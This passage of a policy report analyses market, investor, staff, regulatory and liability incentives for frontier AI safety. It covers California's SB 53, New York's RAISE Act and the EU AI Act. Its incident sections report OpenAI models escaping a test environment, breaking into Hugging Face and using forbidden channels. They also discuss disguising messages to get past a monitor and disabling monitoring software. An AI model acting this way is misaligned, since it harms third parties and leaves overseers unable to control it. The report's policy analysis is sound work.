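It also doesn't mean that the agencies do enough for society, because these comparisons leave out travellers' losses. Suppose accidents also do travellers uncompensated harm equal to the agencies' losses, and that training could eventually remove all of that harm. By Tsoy's formulas, the best level of safety data is then about a third higher than the level the agencies choose. If travellers' losses are nine times the agencies' losses, the best level is nearly three times what the agencies choose. In that case the agencies bear a tenth of the harm, so this is the externality from the start of the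 report, with *s* equal to 10%.

### Harms that buyers pay to avoid

Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and considers only smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate. Market incentives are limited to roughly the same kind of error. The agencies pay for safety because they notice the accidents and lose money from them. The same is true of a software company whose coding assistant introduces bugs, a law firm whose confidential documents leak, or anyone whose AI agent deletes files it was told to leave alone. These buyers can complain, demand a discount or change supplier.

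Buyers are worse at rewarding protection against rare failures than against common ones. Suppose a failure would cost a business $10 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. A safeguard that cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 would be worth $900 a year. But among 1,000 customers, the failure would happen about once a decade without the safeguard and once a century with it, so no buyer could tell from experience which provider had built the safeguard.

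Delayed harms are also hard for customers to take into account. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic concedes in its public offering documents that the effects of regular AI use on mental health and cognitive development are not yet fully understood. A manager choosing a chatbot for next year's budget can hardly put a price on those effects.

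When the victim is a stranger, the buyer may even prefer a product without the safeguard. A model that refuses to write a convincing phishing email protects the person who would have received it, but is less useful to the fraudster who pays for the model. Legitimate customers can also object to safeguards. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to back down on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The dispute shows that a safeguard can lose a developer a sale and that a rival may be ready to take it, though the military is an unusual customer and one case doesn't show what buyers in general want.

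Large customers have particular influence. The New Republic notes that two of them account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. They could demand stricter or looser safeguards, depending on whom the safeguards protect.

### Where alignment work is also product work

Much alignment research makes a model easier to sell. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to follow instructions, which is what most customers pay for. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan adds that when these models do stray, the consequences can be worse.

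Customers can reward good behaviour only when they can see it. A customer who sees only the finished work will pay as much for a well-concealed failure as for a success, at least until the failure is discovered. Sales therefore reward a developer for making a model look obedient, and for real obedience only as far as customers can tell the difference. They also give developers little reason to fund research on how a model would behave if it had an opportunity to escape control, since a typical customer never gives it one. Customers give developers some reason to protect a model against theft, because they care about the security of their own data, but a stolen copy would mostly endanger other people.

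The market's influence also depends on developers selling their models, because a model kept internal has no customers who could leave. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

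### Staff who object

Employees can see things that customers cannot, including unreleased models, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Anthropic lists failure to keep key staff among the risks to its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that wants to keep employees who worry about safety has a commercial reason to take their concerns seriously.

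Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, rather than fake.

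Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, Mills reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That makes his warning hard to dismiss as promotion for the company, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His complaint was about what a race would force the company to do later, so it is better evidence of competitive pressure than of skipped safeguards.

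Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also quotes him qualifying this: he considers the risk from present models low but fears what may happen once AI systems improve themselves. If he is right, customers choosing between today's models have almost no reason to pay for protection against the danger that worries him most.

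His colleague Samuel Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The companies in Tan's race model keep building for the second reason.

Collective pressure from staff has had some effect, but it has not produced a lasting slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response, took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents where their models had acted without permission. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, then its strongest public model.

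By November, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates had told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. These are anonymous accounts of fears and disagreements, and people with serious concerns are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security.

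Employees also have financial reasons not to challenge their company over safety. Many hold shares that gain value when the company grows, and someone who resigns in protest may forfeit some of them, as Coxon did. Resignations can also weaken pressure from staff if the people most worried about safety leave first, because fewer remain to object. The exception is when the departures are embarrassing or disruptive enough to change the company's plans.

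### Investors and the cost of waiting

Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, a figure Mills cites in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026). To profit from that spending, frontier developers have to stay ahead of competitors, and Mills argues that speed is much more lucrative than caution.

Anthropic's contracts show why delaying a release is expensive. The company agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity was available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so this contract at its full rate would take more than half of that revenue. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how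 much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. Delaying a release by a month therefore postpones revenue while the fixed costs continue, which raises *C*, the cost of any safeguard that takes time.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a structure that limits what impatient shareholders can do about such delays. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator, describes three main parts:

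- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.
- A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company that the seven co-founders control holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

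The structure therefore prevents ordinary shareholders from replacing a board they find too cautious, but it also gives them little power to replace one they find reckless. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and observes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust is meant for good governance in general, not specifically for AI safety.

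Investors without votes can still sell their shares, which can push the price down. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and makes pay in shares less attractive to staff. Commentators think caution might lower it in several ways. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts may judge Anthropic slow and "too safe". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the company less because of its public benefit duty. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to the brand but tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit sales. All three are predictions rather than observations of what investors have done. Anthropic also has some room to ignore investors for a while.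 Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion in hand at the time of the filing, though it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

Shareholders have reasons to want safeguards. Boston 25 News counted 93 pages describing risks to the business in the 335-page filing. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, including a competitor's, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies would want all of them to be careful. But each company suffers only part of the reputational damage from its own accidents, and some of the damage from its rivals' accidents however careful it has been, so shared reputation is a better argument for a common rule than for caution by one company.

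An IPO filing is meant partly to warn investors that they could lose money on their shares. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

Competition from open-weight models adds to the pressure on prices. Their developers publish the learned numbers that make them work, so other companies can run and modify them. Mills reports that they can cost less to run, and that some buyers consider them safer. In Tsoy's economic model, a customer who could switch to an open-weight model negotiates a lower fee, but the provider invests as much in safety as before. The provider still receives the same share of whatever an extra safeguard saves the customer, so adding one is just as profitable. This holds only while the provider earns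 enough to stay in business. If the customer does switch, it loses the benefit of the provider's safety training, and total investment in safety can fall.

### Whether incidents have cost anything

If markets punish dangerous behaviour, a company whose systems harm outsiders should lose customers, revenue or value. Anthropic warns in its filing that safety failures could hurt its brand and results, and that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense. These are possible losses, and companies going public have legal reasons to list them generously.

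Sales in the third quarter of 2026 provide a rough test. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% over the previous quarter, but far more slowly than before. He attributes the slowdown to the quality of its models, customers' concerns about how long it kept their data, and perhaps the season. Better models could have offset the effect of lost trust on OpenAI's sales, so the comparison does not prove that customers were indifferent to the break-in. But the concern about data retention fits the general pattern, because it involves customers' own information, whereas the break-in harmed a third party.

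Share prices provide no clearer evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading on 24 November, the day Mills published the employees' fears about unreleased models. Only the timing connects the fall to Mills's article. None of these accounts traces a loss of customers, revenue or market value to a safety incident.

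Companies sometimes hold back without having suffered such a loss. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It then limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Most of the people this protected were not OpenAI's customers, which counts against the strong form of the incentive claim. But the delay was short, and Astra was publicly available within three weeks of that report. OpenAI also had to satisfy people other than its customers. It was preparing to sell shares while trying to convince governments that its models did not pose unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

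## What the law requires and what a breach costs

In the example from the start of the report, a $10 million safeguard (*C*) would save the developer only $5 million (*sB*), so the developer has no financial reason to build it. A government can change that by fining developers that leave the safeguard out. If *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance that the developer has to pay it, building the safeguard makes financial sense when *sB* + *pF* > *C*. Here, the expected fine (*pF*) has to be more than $5 million.

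A fine works this way only if the law requires the safeguard, and many laws require disclosure instead. For example, a law might require restaurants to display their hygiene rating rather than to keep raw meat below a certain temperature. Disclosure can still change how a kitchen operates, but only if diners, staff or investors act on what they learn.

Three laws matter most for frontier developers:

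| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, defined by revenue | Developers of models with "systemic risk", generally those trained with over 10²⁵ operations |
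| Main demand | Disclosure, plus any safeguards the developer has promised | Mostly disclosure | Safeguards and disclosure |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

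### California: keeping one's own promises

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, and only they face its fines. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

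A large developer must publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

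- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. But SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify the protections. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls this a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards.

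SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. A developer that promises to stop training at a certain threshold risks a fine if it continues, whereas a promise only to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep precise promises but also a reason to avoid making them. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

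Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified for this protection, although California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report violations of SB 53.

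Legislators weakened the bill in response to its opponents. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that were due to start in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

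### When losing control counts as an incident

Legislators also narrowed the incidents that developers must report, limiting some categories to cases where harm occurred. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

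The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the definition leaves out. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, and they had also used websites and communication channels that internal rules put off limits, according to the Commission's account in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). There are no reports that anyone died or was hurt. SB 53 has four definitions of a critical safety incident:

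- *Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its learned numbers), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury.* Without an injury, the break-in does not qualify, whatever the models reached.
- *Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.* The break-in resembles two of the three kinds of conduct in the law, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of control. But it came nowhere near 50 casualties, and there are no reports of damage approaching $1 billion.
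- *Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury.* The models acted outside their developer's control, but again nobody was hurt.
- *A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.* This definition requires no injury, so it is the only one that the break-in might plausibly meet.

The fourth definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion probably does not apply here, because OpenAI's models were in a test of hacking skill, not one designed to find out whether they would deceive their developer. It is less clear that the models deceived OpenAI. An agent that openly posts messages on a forbidden website is disobeying its developer, but it is not deceiving it unless it does something like disguise the messages to get past a monitor. Someone would also have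 to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI had to make these judgements first, because the law relies on developers to recognise their own incidents. The public cannot check what OpenAI decided, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, but a lawsuit after the event cannot provide early warning of it.

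A narrow definition spares a small state office many trivial reports, and companies may investigate minor faults more frankly if they don't have to send every finding to the government. But it also means companies don't have to report a loss of control that hurts nobody, which could warn the regulator before anyone is injured. If a more capable model later escapes in the same way and injures people, the duty to report will begin only after the harm is done.

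### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed more from California's law than it does now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

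Like California's law, the amendments define a large frontier developer by revenue instead of computing power, so fewer companies have additional obligations. They left the main transparency requirements largely intact, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols, so this is mostly a disclosure law too.

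New York's law differs from California's mainly in timing and supervision. Developers must disclose an incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the law. This office and the Attorney General will each enforce parts of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can also write rules, so it may be able to clarify the law's requirements without waiting for legislators.

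Fines start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. These fines are higher than California's but less than the $5 million needed in the opening example, even if the developer were certain to pay.

### Europe: a duty to reduce the risk

The EU AI Act requires more than disclosure. Under *Article 55*, a developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the most capable models could cause harm across the whole EU. The compliance guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, so the European law can reach smaller models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing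 a model openly does not exempt its developer from these duties, though models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period.

A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing that ability counts as a risk even if no one is injured.

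For each of the four risks, a signatory has to:

1. Write scenarios in which the harm could come about.
2. Test the model for relevant abilities and tendencies, such as evading oversight, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.
3. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the model with measurable risk tiers, at least one of which it has not yet reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in the tests.
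5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable.

For example, a developer might treat the risk as unacceptable once a model can disable its monitoring software in 10% of attempts. It might act at 5% to allow for tests that miss some of the model's ability. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it could not continue developing, selling or using the model until it had reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. California's law requires such a pause only if the developer has written one into its own framework.

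The developer still chooses the tiers and could choose lenient ones, but it must justify its choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Samwald and colleagues point out that following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer has obeyed the Act, so the Commission can find that a developer followed its own policy and still did too little.

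The Code's demands are limited by what anyone knows how to do. It requires tests that are at least state of the art, but it lists techniques that give strong numerical guarantees about a model's behaviour only as one example of a possible safeguard. A developer could therefore comply fully and still not be sure that it can control its model. Stronger enforcement would not fix that, because nobody has invented a method that would provide this assurance.

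The Code's reporting rules are broader than California's. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Cyberattacks count as breaches even if nobody is hurt, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would normally fall under the five-day rule. Under the Code, developers should also take account of near misses.

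Europe's rules are weaker than California's for models that a company uses only internally. The Code applies throughout a model's life, including development, but the full risk assessment and the report to the AI Office are due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own researchers might never reach that deadline.

### The price of a breach

A breach is profitable when the gain from it is larger than the expected fine, *pF*, so to deter it, the chance of punishment has to be at least the gain divided by the fine. In the opening example, the developer gains $5 million by leaving out the safeguard. A single $1 million fine cannot deter that even if punishment is certain, so California would have to prove at least five violations and collect the maximum for each. SB 53 limits the fine "per violation" without explaining how to count violations,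 so a court might find several in one episode. But if the developer never promised the safeguard in its framework, leaving it out breaks no rule and *F* is zero.

The maximum is even smaller relative to a large developer's revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes.

In Europe, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. A fine of that size would deter the $5 million breach if the chance of paying it were above 0.25%. The maximum for a fine in 2026 would be much lower, because it would be based on revenue from 2025, when Anthropic was far smaller.

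Expensive safeguards are harder to enforce. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $200 million more than it would save. The maximum fine of $2 billion would deter the developer from skipping the tests only if the chance of paying it were above 10%. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, or $200 million, the developer would break even if punishment were certain and profit on average if it were not.

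The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Large fines are still realistic. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose a tenth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU. At the third-quarter rate, exclusion from that market would cost the company about $570 million a month, and the total would exceed the $2 billion fine in less than four months. Since many of its computing costs are fixed, most of the lost revenue would be lost profit. Unlike a one-time fine, the losses from a restriction continue until the developer fixes the problem, and in the meantime fewer people are exposed to the model.

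The Commission may well not use this power often. Withdrawing a popular model would hurt the European businesses that rely on it, and a developer might expect them to lobby on its behalf. The legal wording is also mild. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request" these measures, and the penalty for refusing is a fine under the same 3% limit. A European recall also might not stop a developer from running the model on its own computers in California.

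The chance of being caught depends on the regulator. SB 53 gives no official the power to test a model, so California relies on developers' own reports, whistleblowers and contradictions that outsiders find in published documents. The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model. It is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to trust developers' results.

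### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Its notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists loss of control among the risks that developers must address and mentions recent public concern about AI acting outside human control. At the same time, the Commission announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on these models. Both could make it more likely to learn of a breach.

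The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. The AI Office sent them on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. The legal site Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The error may have arisen because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August.

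More than 30 companies received requests. Borak describes questions about safety, security and training, while Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of that data nor taken part in informal talks. If Mondaq is right, far fewer than 30 companies may have had to answer questions about safety.

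A request for information is a preliminary step and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, but ignoring one or giving misleading answers can lead to a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model and then require changes. The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, Arab48 reported.

The Commission's public tone has hardened. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents.

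The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, with formal powers as an option when talks are not enough. Talks may uncover more than a hostile investigation would, particularly while developers know far more than the regulator. But a developer that expects talks before any penalty has less to fear from a first breach.

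The AI Office also has few people for the job. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request, and testing a single frontier model can occupy a whole team. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office but does not replace full-time staff. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain called the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

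### Washington and the states

In the United States, the largest uncertainty is whether the state laws will remain in force. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Governor Hochul signed New York's law soon afterwards. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, where a judge would decide whether they conflict with federal law or the Constitution.

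Congress, unlike the president, can override state laws through *preemption*. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can choose to override others on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, contains a preemption clause that lawmakers have rewritten. Small changes in the wording of such a clause can decide how much state law remains. A clause that overrode every state law on the safety of frontier models would end most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Most of both laws would probably survive a clause that overrode only state rules that contradict federal ones, since a developer can usually send separate reports to the federal and state governments.

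California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict. SB 53 also overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Preemption could strengthen or weaken developers' incentives, depending on what replaces the state rules. A federal law with larger fines and government testing would raise *F* and *p* and apply in all fifty states. A law that replaced state penalties with only voluntary standards would reduce *pF* to zero for the duties it displaced. The White House accord is voluntary, so it would not restore those penalties.

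The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, whose members could rewrite the preemption clause again.

### Stale rules and small firms

Critics of these laws object that AI changes faster than legislation. Thresholds based on computing power, for example, can become outdated as training methods improve. If an equally dangerous model could be trained with a tenth of the computing power, one that once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁵ and would fall below California's threshold. It would still be above Europe's, but a second tenfold improvement would take it below that one too.

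Lawmakers can make rules easier to update, but doing so has drawbacks. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final version, the Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, and the legislature has to enact them. Europe's Code ties many duties to the "state of the art", so those duties change as the field advances, without anyone amending a law. Virkkunen similarly defends the AI Act, pointing out that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the expert panel advises on new risks.

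Hochul objected that companies could not tell what the first version of the RAISE Act required of them, and the same objection can be made to flexible rules in general. A precise rule specifies exactly what a developer must do but may soon be out of date, while a rule that requires "appropriate" safeguards stays relevant but leaves room for argument. Flexible rules suit a fast-changing technology better if the regulator has enough experts to win some of those arguments. The European regulator has only 40 safety staff, so lack of expertise is a serious weakness in the European approach.

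Another objection is that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. A company with thousands of employees can easily assign twenty people to write risk reports, but a start-up of thirty cannot. A fine could also ruin a small company. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 million could be fined half of it, although the law requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate.

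These laws already spare small firms for the most part. California reserves its fines and its most demanding duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York has also moved to a revenue test. Samwald and colleagues let smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. Few start-ups can afford to train a model above either computing threshold, and those that build products on someone else's model do not take on its developer's duties.

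The exemptions leave a gap, because a small company's model can also be dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. A revenue test is especially likely to miss a new company that has raised billions from investors but has not yet sold much. Such a company could train a model as capable as any on the market without facing any of SB 53's fines.

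## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

A fine goes to the government, and the law usually caps it in advance. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The payment goes to the victims and grows with the harm, so liability can in principle bring *s*, the share of the harm that a developer bears, close to one.

Suppose an accident would do harm *H*, and a safeguard costing *C* a year cuts the yearly chance of the accident from *q*₀ to *q*₁. The safeguard prevents expected harm of *B* = (*q*₀ − *q*₁)*H* a year. A developer that expects to pay for all of *H* saves money by building the safeguard whenever *C* < *B*, which is also when society gains from it.

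For example, suppose an accident would cost outsiders $500 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year. One safeguard costs $3 million a year and cuts the chance to 1%, which prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. A second safeguard also costs $3 million a year but cuts the chance only from 1% to 0.8%, which prevents another $1 million a year. The developer saves money by building the first and leaving out the second.

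### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand defined reasonable care by the same comparison of costs, so a developer is negligent if it leaves out a safeguard that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If courts made no mistakes, the yearly costs in the example would be, in millions of dollars:

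| Safeguards built | Spending on safeguards | Expected harm | Developer's total cost under negligence | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First only | 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Building only the first safeguard is cheapest under either rule, but the remaining $5 million of expected harm falls on outsiders under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. If the project earns $6 million a year before these costs, the developer makes $3 million under negligence and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would lose $2 million, so it drops the project. Dropping it is the right decision if nobody else benefits, but customers often do. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company that pays for all the harm may hold back products worth having.

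Negligence also requires a court to know which safeguards were worth building. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) points out that, in practice, courts mostly compare a company with the best practices in its industry. A developer may then escape liability for leaving out a safeguard that none of its rivals use, and has little to gain from inventing better safeguards. Under strict liability, however, any accident it prevents saves it money.

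US law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. Courts have not settled the question, and lawyers are arguing both negligence and strict liability. Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of both in a suit over harm linked to ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

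### Harm that nobody pays for

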